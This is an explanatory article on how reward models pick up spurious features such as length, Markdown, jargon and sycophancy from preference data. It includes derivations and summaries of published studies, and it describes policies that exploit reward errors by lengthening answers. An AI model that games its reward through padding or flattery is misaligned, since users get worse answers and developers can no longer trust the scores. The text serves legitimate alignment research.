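# Spurious features and community-specific artefacts in reward model training data

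## What a reward model learns from, and what counts as a spurious feature

A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models because training requires far more judgements than people could give. A reward model learns from examples of human judgements, but it can fit those examples by relying on features that happen to accompany good answers, such as length, layout or the conventions of the website the text came from. Its scores can then look accurate on text similar to the training examples but be wrong on other text.

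### Comparison pairs and the score

A reward model usually learns from comparison pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. These labels are relative, so both responses may be right or both wrong. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response is often incorrect and was chosen only because it was better than the alternative.

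To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. They then need a rule that connects the numbers with the labels. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

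P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises relative to the other response's. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of −log P(preferred over rejected) across all pairs.

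Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 means the model predicts that a judge will prefer A with probability of about 0.69. If the judge did prefer A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, and the next training step widens the gap a little. If the judge preferred B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17, and the step narrows the gap with a push on the scores that is more than twice as strong.

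Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference, because the difference is still 0.8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the same holds for any amount that depends only on the prompt. A response to a cooking question and a response to a legal question may therefore differ in quality even if both score 1.2. The same work recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, not by its raw scores. Because both responses share the prompt, the loss depends only on what differs between them, and any difference that predicts the label can lower it, whether or not that difference was the judge's reason for the choice.

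*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions the formula requires: preferences are transitive, a single scalar determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and the pairs are independent, with no effects of particular annotators. It adds that real data often violate them. Two of these assumptions bear on spurious features. If some judges like thorough answers and others like brief ones, a single scalar has to average their preferences. And because the formula assumes no annotator effects, a habit of one rater, or of one crowd of voters, enters the score as if it were quality.

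### How developers use the score, and why its errors grow

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which developers sample N responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the parameters of a language model, called the policy, so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the policy drifts from the starting model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models produce the same responses with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different.

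A small error in the score does little harm when the task is to rank two given responses, but it does more once a policy searches for high scores, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the mildest case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, four fifths of any apparent gain is real, so a response that scores 3 points above average is on average 2.4 points better, and one that scores 5 points above is on average 4 points better. The shortfall grows as the policy finds higher-scoring responses, but their expected quality still rises.

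Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score, which rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and peaked at d = α/(2β). Simple independent noise cannot produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues expect that most of it comes from responses outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

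Unlike noise, this kind of error affects all long responses, so a policy can exploit it by making its responses longer and longer. It doesn't have to find an individual response that the reward model happens to overrate.

How much search a reward model can withstand also depends on how many comparisons it was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and with N up to 8,192. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a term that rises by only about 40 per cent across that range. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact shape of the curve. The theory behind the law treats the quality of each response as an independent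 draw, with no shared features such as length, so it describes a limit that comes from having too few labels. Labels that consistently favour the wrong thing are a separate problem, and neither experiment could show how large that problem is with human labellers, because a model gave the labels in both.

### Who writes the text and who judges it

Labels come mainly from three sources, and they differ in who wrote the responses as well as in who judged them.

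In rated data, people compare responses written by language models. These people may be paid, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), for which the data company Scale AI sent each prompt and two responses to three to five annotators. The annotators chose among six degrees of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to the reverse, or marked both responses as invalid. They could not choose a tie. Their raw agreement was moderate, at 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements for each task, and dropped tasks where even these differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose to 0.878 on the remaining 7,118 pairs. Part of that rise comes from removing the pairs on which people disagreed, so a reward model trained on the filtered data doesn't learn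 from those pairs. Volunteers supply the same kind of data on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The voter has usually written the prompt too.

In vote-derived data, people both write the replies and judge them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took posts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora as prompts, drew two replies to each with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and marked the reply with more net votes as preferred. Stack Exchange alone gave them about 15 million pairs. The writers are forum users answering in public, and the judges are members who read the thread and chose to vote. Nobody asked these voters which of the two replies was better; the researchers paired the replies afterwards and compared their vote totals.

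In AI-labelled data, language models usually write the responses and another language model judges them. The early large-scale example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model reads a prompt, two responses and some principles written by people, then picks the response that fits the principles better. Much of the appeal is the price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but a bias recurs in every one. Some judging models favour their own way of writing, for example, and their labels then favour it throughout the dataset. "Low bias" is a generous description of human labels, though, since Lambert himself counts verbosity and formatting habits among the biases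 of human preference data.

A program can often check the answer to a mathematics or coding problem, so no judge is needed to label it correct or incorrect. Most questions people ask a chatbot cannot be checked this way.

### Spurious features and artefacts

A spurious feature is a property of a response that predicts the preference label in the training data but does not make the response good. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) formalizes this by dividing the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the causal attributes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires the reward model's score to stay the same if only a non-causal attribute changes.

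Formatting can be changed while leaving almost everything else about a response the same. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) write the same response twice, once with Markdown (the markup for headings, bullets and bold type) and once in plain text with the same words, and define format bias by the difference between the two scores. Length is harder to isolate, because any words added to an answer must either add content or repeat what is already there.

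An artefact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how the data was collected rather than from the quality it is meant to record. A community artefact comes from the norms, audience or voting system of a single community, such as a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) or a Stack Exchange site. Artefacts are properties of datasets, whereas spurious features are properties of texts, and either can occur without the other. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6 per cent of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5 per cent. One explanation that Wang and colleagues consider is that people tend to prefer what they read last. If so, the difference is an artefact, but a reward model that scores one response at a time cannot learn it because it does not receive the order as input. The other explanation is that stronger models wrote more of the second responses. In that case the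 labels may be correct, but they would also correlate with the stronger models' style.

In an invented example, someone asks a baking subreddit why her bread comes out dense. The reply that gets more votes is 180 words long. It explains that the dough hasn't risen for long enough, describes how to test it by pressing it with a finger, and ends with a remark about Kevin, a neglected sourdough starter that the regulars have joked about for years. The other reply is 30 words long and tells her to let the dough rise longer.

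If the finger test were replaced with pleasantries, the asker would be worse off. She values that detail, and a reward model ought to learn it. Stretching the losing reply to 180 words by making its single point six times would not help her, so she doesn't value length itself. But detail takes words, and across thousands of threads the longer reply will often be the more detailed one, so length predicts the vote. This makes length a spurious feature, even if there was no fault in how the data was collected.

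Deleting the joke about Kevin would lose the asker nothing, because it shows only that the writer is a forum regular. Newcomers don't know the joke, so it need not appear equally often in winning and losing replies and cancel out. If regulars collect more votes, because they know what the members like or because the members know them, the joke will appear more often in winning replies. This correlation is a community artefact, and it makes the mention of Kevin a spurious feature. A reward model that learns this feature will give a higher score to any answer that mentions Kevin, whoever reads it.

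This assumes that the score is for an assistant that answers the general public. If the moderators of the baking subreddit wanted to predict which new replies their members will enjoy, Kevin would be a useful feature, and a model that ignored it would predict less well. Length can also be a legitimate feature, since people who hear answers read aloud have a reason to prefer short ones that is unrelated to detail. Style can matter in its own right too. Lambert describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style, of making answers warm and easy to use, and many people want that from a chatbot. The formal definitions don't settle which features are spurious, because somebody has to decide which attributes to list as causal before applying them.

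The choice affects how test scores should be interpreted. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues found that reward models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers as training data and model size increased, but showed no such trend on test sets of subjective preference. They explain this partly by the models becoming more neutral about style, while some of those test sets favoured particular styles. That neutrality is a defect if the score is meant to track what the judges like, but if it is meant to track whether the answer is sound, the model is losing points for an improvement.

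## Why fitting comparisons teaches shortcuts

A shortcut is a spurious feature that a reward model relies on in place of the quality it accompanies. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (siding with the user's beliefs) as examples. Some shortcuts fade during training, but even a model with the lowest possible loss can rely on shortcuts, because using any difference between two responses that helps predict the label lowers the Bradley–Terry loss.

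### The best weights for two features

Suppose a reward model receives two features of each response, a content feature that measures how good the answer is and a style feature such as length. Its score is a weighted sum of the two, and training chooses the weights. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, each comparison can be represented by a vector d, which contains the preferred response's content and style values minus the rejected response's. Assume that d follows a normal distribution across the dataset, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The mean gives the average difference in each feature, while Σ describes how widely the differences vary and whether they vary together.

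To find the best weights, imagine that someone shuffles the two responses in every pair and hides the label. The difference x between the first response and the second is then d if the preferred response came first, and −d if it came second. So x comes from a normal distribution with mean μ in one case and mean −μ in the other, with the same Σ in both. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the first response is the preferred one as the ratio of the two densities. The squared terms cancel, which leaves

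log (P(first preferred) / P(second preferred)) = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x

The Bradley–Terry model sets the same log-odds equal to the score difference, wᵀx. The two agree for every x when

w = 2Σ⁻¹μ

No other weights have a lower loss, because the average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

Let Σ be the identity matrix, so that both differences have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and let the mean be 0.5 for content and 0.25 for style. The weights are then 1 and 0.5. The model ranks a pair correctly when wᵀd is positive, which happens with probability Φ(wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is 71.2 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for a model that uses content alone. Using the style feature therefore adds about two percentage points of accuracy and lowers the training loss.

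The style feature can lower accuracy by more than that when the text changes. If better answers tend to be shorter in the new text, making the mean style difference −0.5, the two-feature model's accuracy falls to 58.8 per cent, while content alone still gets 69.1. Even if better and worse answers have the same average length, the two-feature model gets only 67.3 per cent, because differences in length then add only noise to its scores. It does better than content alone only if the mean style difference is at least 0.12, nearly half the value in the training data.

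### Why partly visible quality matters

In the example, content and style vary independently. In real answers they often vary together, because detail takes words. If both differences have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the formula gives style a weight of

w(style) = 2(μ(style) − ρ μ(content)) / (1 − ρ²)

The product ρ μ(content) is the average style difference predicted from the content difference. The best weight for style is nonzero only if the actual average differs from this prediction. If the means stay at 0.5 and 0.25 and ρ is 0.5, the predicted style difference is also 0.25, so the best weight for style is zero. Preferred answers are still longer on average, but once the model has compared their content, length adds no information about the label.

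A reward model rarely measures the quality of an answer without error. Suppose its content feature equals true quality plus an error unrelated to style, and let R be the share of the feature's variance that comes from true quality. Suppose too that better answers tend to be longer. The content feature then accounts for only a fraction R of the average difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. The model can use the remaining 1 − R to predict preferences by giving weight to length. If R is 0.8, for instance, a fifth of the length difference is left over, and the best weight for length is positive.

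A reward model may be unable to tell whether the court cases cited in a legal answer exist. If writers who check their citations also tend to write more, length is weak evidence of the care that the model can't measure directly. Using length then improves the model's predictions of which answers judges prefer, even if every judge checked the citations and none cared about length. But the model will also reward padding in an answer full of invented cases.

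### The general result

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for any number of features, without assuming a normal distribution. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparison pairs without a separate reward model. If the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features, DPO uses the same logistic loss on feature differences, except that the score difference is multiplied by a constant β, which controls how closely the policy must stay to its starting point. When β is 1 and the starting weights are zero, the calculation is the same as for an ordinary reward model.

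The paper divides the features into core features (it calls them "causal"), which determine how good a response is, and spurious features, which don't. It then identifies two properties of a dataset that can lead a reward model to put weight on the spurious features.

Mean spurious bias is an average difference in a spurious feature between preferred and rejected responses, like the 0.25 in the example. Before the first training step, all score differences are zero, so the model gives each response in a pair a one-half probability of being preferred. The first step therefore changes each weight in proportion to the average difference in its feature. If preferred responses are longer on average, this step increases the weight on length.

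Later steps could undo this, so Moya and colleagues also solve for the point at which training stops changing the weights. With one core feature c and one spurious feature s, their solution for the spurious weight is

θ(s) = (2/β) × (M(cc) μ(s) − M(cs) μ(c)) / (M(cc) M(ss) − M(cs)²)

Each M is the average product of two feature differences. For example, M(cs) is the average of the core difference times the spurious difference. Unlike covariances, these averages don't subtract the means first. In the earlier example, this makes the weights 0.76 and 0.38 instead of 1 and 0.5. Their ratio is the same, so the model ranks every pair the same way.

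The first term in the numerator is the contribution of mean spurious bias. The second comes from core–spurious correlation (a nonzero M(cs)) and can produce reliance on length even if preferred and rejected responses have the same average length. If the mean style difference in the earlier example is zero and the correlation is 0.5, the best weights are 1.33 for content and −0.67 for style. The negative style weight means that the model penalises long answers, although the paper's description of weight leaking from core features into spurious ones suggests a reward for length. The weight is negative because part of the variation in the content feature moves with length, which no longer predicts the label by itself. Subtracting some of the length removes part of that useless variation.

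A reward model that penalises length still relies on it, because the score changes when only the style does. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore measure reliance as the average square of the spurious features' contribution to the score difference, so positive and negative weights both count.

### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes that the features are fixed and training changes only the weights. No feature may be an exact combination of the others, or the weights would have no unique solution. Score differences must also stay small, because the proof replaces the logistic curve with a straight line. The line is off by less than 0.02 for score differences up to 1, and by less than 0.12 for differences up to 2. The Gaussian derivation does not require small score differences, but it holds only for Gaussian differences.

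The numerical prediction can be inaccurate when score differences are larger. In one simulation, the labels depended only on core features, and the score differences grew beyond the small range. The weights on the spurious features overshot the predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 training steps.

The paper also assumes that human preferences would stay the same if only the spurious features changed. If "preferences" means the choices annotators record, this conflicts with one of the paper's own examples, in which annotators prefer longer responses of equal quality. The formula for the weights still holds, since it uses only averages of the data. But the assumption affects whether a spurious feature's weight is a mistake about what people chose or an accurate record of a taste that developers would rather leave out.

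The word "generically" in the theorem matters more. According to the theorem, either mean spurious bias or core–spurious correlation generically leads to a nonzero spurious weight, except where the two terms cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would almost never happen if a dataset's averages were chosen at random, but they aren't. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and depend only on core features that the model receives in full, the terms always cancel. Any average difference in length is then exactly what its correlation with the core features implies, as in the example with a weight of zero.

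In a reply to a reader of *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, their post explaining the paper, the researchers write that, under their assumptions, ordinary training will put weight on how good a response looks even with infinite preference data that perfectly match how good it is. That claim needs qualifying, because training need not do this when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and quality is fully visible. It does so only if something breaks the cancellation. In real preference data, the most likely causes are that the model measures quality poorly and that judges respond to style.

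### From reliance to errors

Weight on a spurious feature does no harm while new text resembles the training text. Moya and colleagues show that if the core features keep the same averages, the first-order change in the model's average log-likelihood is β/2 times the spurious weight times the change in the mean spurious difference. Relying on the feature therefore lowers the log-likelihood when the mean moves against the sign of the weight, as in the example where it went from 0.25 to −0.5.

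They also split the shortfall on new text into two parts. The first comes from having a finite sample of training pairs, and it shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs. The second is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best weights for the new one. More pairs from the same source don't reduce this gap, because they only bring the model closer to the best weights for the training distribution.

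An experiment with a small neural network followed this pattern. The researchers scrambled core and spurious features together with a random nonlinear function, so that the network didn't receive them separately, and then tested the network on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the network was mostly following the spurious features on these pairs.

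They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees had no bearing on quality, but in the training data they had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value. Accuracy was 92 per cent on pairs like those in training, 74 per cent on pairs without the correlation and 64 per cent on pairs with the correlation reversed. Adding pairs of equally good hotels with random labels, a method called tie training, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

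The hotel result is not a straightforward case of the theorem, because the prompts contained the facts that determined each hotel's value and the model did not have to infer a hidden quality. A more likely explanation is that a correlation of 0.99 leaves very few pairs on which the real and the irrelevant facts disagree, so training rarely penalised the model for using the wrong ones. Real preference data rarely contain a spurious feature that reliable. Both experiments used synthetic data, and the researchers name tests on natural preference data as the next step.

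### What a reward model learns first

*WorldPM*, which trained reward models on Stack Exchange votes, provides evidence from natural data. Wang and colleagues split their validation pairs by whether the preferred reply was longer or shorter. Very early in training, the model correctly ranked 82 per cent of the pairs in which it was longer and 57 per cent of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data. Their explanation is that the model first learns the pattern that fits most pairs, and that only training on the remaining pairs moves it towards something that fits both groups.

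The model can't have used length alone, since it would then have scored 100 per cent on one group and zero on the other. Even a modest reliance on length can produce such a gap. The two-feature model with weights 1 and 0.5 gets about 82 per cent of pairs right when the preferred response has more of the style feature and about 56 per cent when it has less. These figures are close to WorldPM's only by coincidence, as the means in the example were chosen for convenience.

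But a model that puts no weight on length can show the same gap. In the version of the example with a correlation of 0.5, where the best style weight is zero, the two accuracies are about 81 and 51 per cent. When a shorter answer wins in that dataset, its content is usually only slightly better, so the pair is hard to judge whether or not the model considers length. The gap alone is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on length.

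Wang and colleagues looked for it with the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 when they always agree, −1 when they always disagree and 0 when they are unrelated. From a table that counts the four combinations, it is

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

where n₁₀, for example, counts the cases in which the answer is yes for the first variable and no for the second. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the first response is the longer one 500 times and the preferred one 500 times, and that it is both in 300 pairs and neither in another 300. People then preferred the longer response in 600 pairs, and φ is (300 × 300 − 200 × 200) / 250,000, or 0.2. If a model chose the longer response in 750 of the same pairs, evenly split between first and second place, its φ would be 0.5.

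Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation (φ) of two style features, length and amount of Markdown, with the human labels and with the models' predictions. Both features correlated positively with the human labels, and consistently more strongly with the predictions. Length correlated more strongly than Markdown with both the labels and the predictions. They conclude that the models relied on style too much.

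The comparison on its own doesn't prove that, because votes contain noise that a model's predictions mostly leave out. Much of what decides a vote has nothing to do with length, which weakens the correlation between votes and length. In the example with a style weight of zero, φ is about 0.20 for the labels and about 0.37 for the predictions, even though the model ignores style. An accurate model's predictions should therefore follow style more closely than people's votes do whenever its content feature is correlated with length.

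The change over time is better evidence. With more data and larger models, accuracy rose while the correlation between predictions and style tended to fall. If the early correlation had come only from longer replies being better, there would be no obvious reason for it to weaken as models became better at recognising good replies. When Wang and colleagues had the models pick the best of 256 responses from a language model, the average length of the chosen response also fell during training, and the model with 72 billion parameters chose shorter responses than the one with 7 billion.

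### Whether data and scale remove the problem

Wang and colleagues suggest that weaknesses of this sort may come from too little training data, while Moya and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind cannot remove them. The two positions are compatible because a partly trained model can rely on style more than the best possible model would, and more data reduces that excess. The theorem is about the reliance on style that remains even in the best possible model.

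Even the reducible part shrinks slowly. If accuracy on pairs where the shorter response won grows with the logarithm of the data, doubling the data from 7.5 million pairs to 15 million improves it by about as much as doubling it from one million to two million. The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned a more general representation of preference. One drop in one training run is weak evidence for that and no reason to expect another.

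Larger models may rely less on style in a way that extra data cannot achieve, because they can compute better features, which the theorem holds fixed. If a larger model detects a wrong proof or a faulty program that a smaller one would miss, its features capture more of the quality, R goes up, and less of the average difference in length is left for a style weight to fit. The WorldPM results fit this account. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalise to any of the tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, whereas the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them as its training data grew. The larger models' predictions also correlated less with style. However, these results do not separate the effect of better features from that of faster learning, so the explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

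Neither remedy works if the labels reflect a preference for style. In the discussion of *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a reader describes judges who go by how good a response looks at a quick glance, which might have a correlation of 0.8 with how good it is. A reward model trained on their labels puts nearly all its weight on this first impression because it predicts the labels best. A larger model with more data would predict the impression more accurately but would be no better at telling which response is good.

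The phi coefficient for the human labels is positive, which may mean that forum voters like long replies or that they like the detail long replies tend to contain. The coefficient cannot show how much each preference contributes. A reward model that learned everything it could learn from the votes would favour both length and detail.

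## Length, formatting and tone in rated comparisons

Language models tend to write longer answers after reinforcement learning from human preferences. Before 2023, most researchers who noticed this attributed it to the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced it mainly to the reward models. Of the three datasets they used, only WebGPT contains judgements by people who compared two answers, in this case long answers to open questions. Stack takes its labels from votes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote the better and the worse answer under different instructions, so nobody judged them.

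### How much of the gain came from length

For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, the policy's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To see how much of the rise in score was associated with longer answers, they grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length ranges and compared the average scores within each range. If answers of the same length score no better after training, the policy has raised its score only by writing longer ones. Improvement within the length ranges made up 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack.

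The figure of 2 per cent is based on few answers, because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. In a second run, a stronger KL penalty kept the answers shorter, and the share rose to 15 per cent. The method also does not separate the effect of length from the effects of anything that comes with it. If a policy learned to add a second reason to every answer, its answers would move into longer groups, and their higher scores would be counted as a gain from length.

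Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Simulated annotators, which are language models prompted to stand in for human judges, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, they preferred the answers of the policy rewarded only for length 56 per cent of the time, and those of the policy trained on the learned reward model 58 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures were 59 and 58 per cent on Stack, and 64 and 63 per cent on RLCD.

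Singhal and colleagues point out that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding description. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how little the learned reward models added to a reward based only on length than of whether judges like length for its own sake.

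Always choosing the longer answer predicts only 55.7 per cent of the WebGPT labels. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. This may be because a small number of easy pairs in which raters preferred the longer answer had a disproportionate effect on training. In the training records, the difference between the two scores stayed near zero for most pairs. Where the difference was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even among the pairs that the model got badly wrong.

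The evidence on newer reward models is more mixed. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, and the best correction method it compares lowers this only to 0.468. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model produced a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a verbose version of the correct one, which averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several newer ones did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity and apparently overcorrected.

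These results are compatible. A model can give higher scores to longer answers in general, because they often contain more information, and still give a lower score to a solution that someone has padded to nearly three times its length.

### Five features, changed one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied this kind of test to five features:

- length, meaning extra words that add no substance
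- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
- jargon, meaning technical terms that the answer doesn't need
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user and praise for the question
- vagueness, meaning many general statements in place of a few specific ones

An answer might say that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague version of the same answer says that exercise helps with weight and supports health.

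To make each pair, GPT-4o first answered a question, then rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared only the two rewrites. Rewriting can also change an answer in unrequested ways, such as smoothing its phrasing, and comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of the feature. Because both versions were rewritten, most of these side effects should cancel.

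The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. Three paid participants judged each pair, except for the vagueness pairs, which the researchers judged themselves.

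Let m be 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version with the feature, and 0 otherwise. Let h be 1 if the majority of human judges prefer that version, and 0 otherwise. The paper then defines, over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m − h|

Skew is how often the model favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them often. If each chooses the vague version in half of the pairs, for example, they may have chosen it in opposite halves.

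The researchers tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of comparison pairs. On average, the models favoured the structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs. Across all five features, they conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations.

People chose the structured version just as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 13 per cent of those pairs. The models favoured the padded version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 per cent for the models and 20.9 per cent for people. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50 per cent.

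The 39.4 per cent should be compared with the disagreement expected by chance. If a model's choices were unrelated to people's, and each still chose the version with the feature as often as it actually did, they would disagree on about 19 per cent of the structure pairs and 49 per cent of the jargon pairs. The models disagreed with people somewhat less often than that on structure, but on jargon their choices did not predict people's preferences.

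Some of the disagreement is also noise in the human judgements. The paper reports an agreement rate of 71.9 per cent for length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the 89 length pairs that produced a majority. With votes that close, even an ideal reward model would sometimes disagree with the majority.

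### Tracing the biases to the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to find where the biases came from. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was labelled as preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent.

The paper also reports the correlation between each feature and the choices made on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. On average, then, people slightly disliked these features when nothing else changed, while the model favoured them. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, which understates the difference because it ignores the opposite signs.

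The imbalances in the training labels explain the reward models' preferences for some features better than others. For structure, the labels, people's choices and the models' preferences all lean in the same direction. For jargon, the imbalance is in the right direction but slight, at 54.4 to 45.6. The labels don't explain the preference for length, which correlated with them about as much as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer version. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* used the same Skywork data and also describes a model that learned to favour length without an explicit preference for it in the training pairs.

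In the two-feature model of the previous section, this preference shouldn't appear on text like the training text, because the best-fitting score has no correlation with length if preferred answers are no longer than rejected ones on average. The preference may come from the reward model's underlying language model, or it may appear only on text unlike the training pairs. Neither paper's evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

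### Whether length is a legitimate signal

Part of the length effect may not be a bias, because a longer answer can contain more information. Singhal and colleagues concede this about their own results. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) uses this idea to explain the effect, dividing an answer's appeal into desirability and information mass, which is roughly how much information the answer gives the reader. Its judges were language models such as GPT-4, so its results support this division for automated judges but don't establish what people respond to.

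The best evidence on whether people value length itself comes from comparing ordinary answers with padded ones. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. When Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers to Arena questions without adding substance, people preferred the shorter version about two-thirds of the time. If people valued length itself, they would have preferred the longer answers in both cases. The most likely explanation is that voters reward something that longer answers tend to contain, although stronger models may also simply write more.

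This doesn't excuse the reward models, which favoured the padded versions too. No single figure says what share of their reliance on length is legitimate, but the numbers from *A Long Way to Go* allow a rough estimate. Suppose that raters had good reason every time they preferred a longer answer. A reward model that fitted their labels perfectly would still give scores that correlate with length. In the two-feature model, that correlation is

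(m/D) × √((1 + D²) / (1 + m²))

where Φ(D) is the reward model's accuracy and Φ(m) is the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins. On WebGPT, the accuracy was 61.5 per cent and the longer answer won 55.7 per cent of the time, so D is 0.29, m is 0.14 and the expected correlation is about 0.5. By coincidence, it is also about 0.5 for Stack and RLCD.

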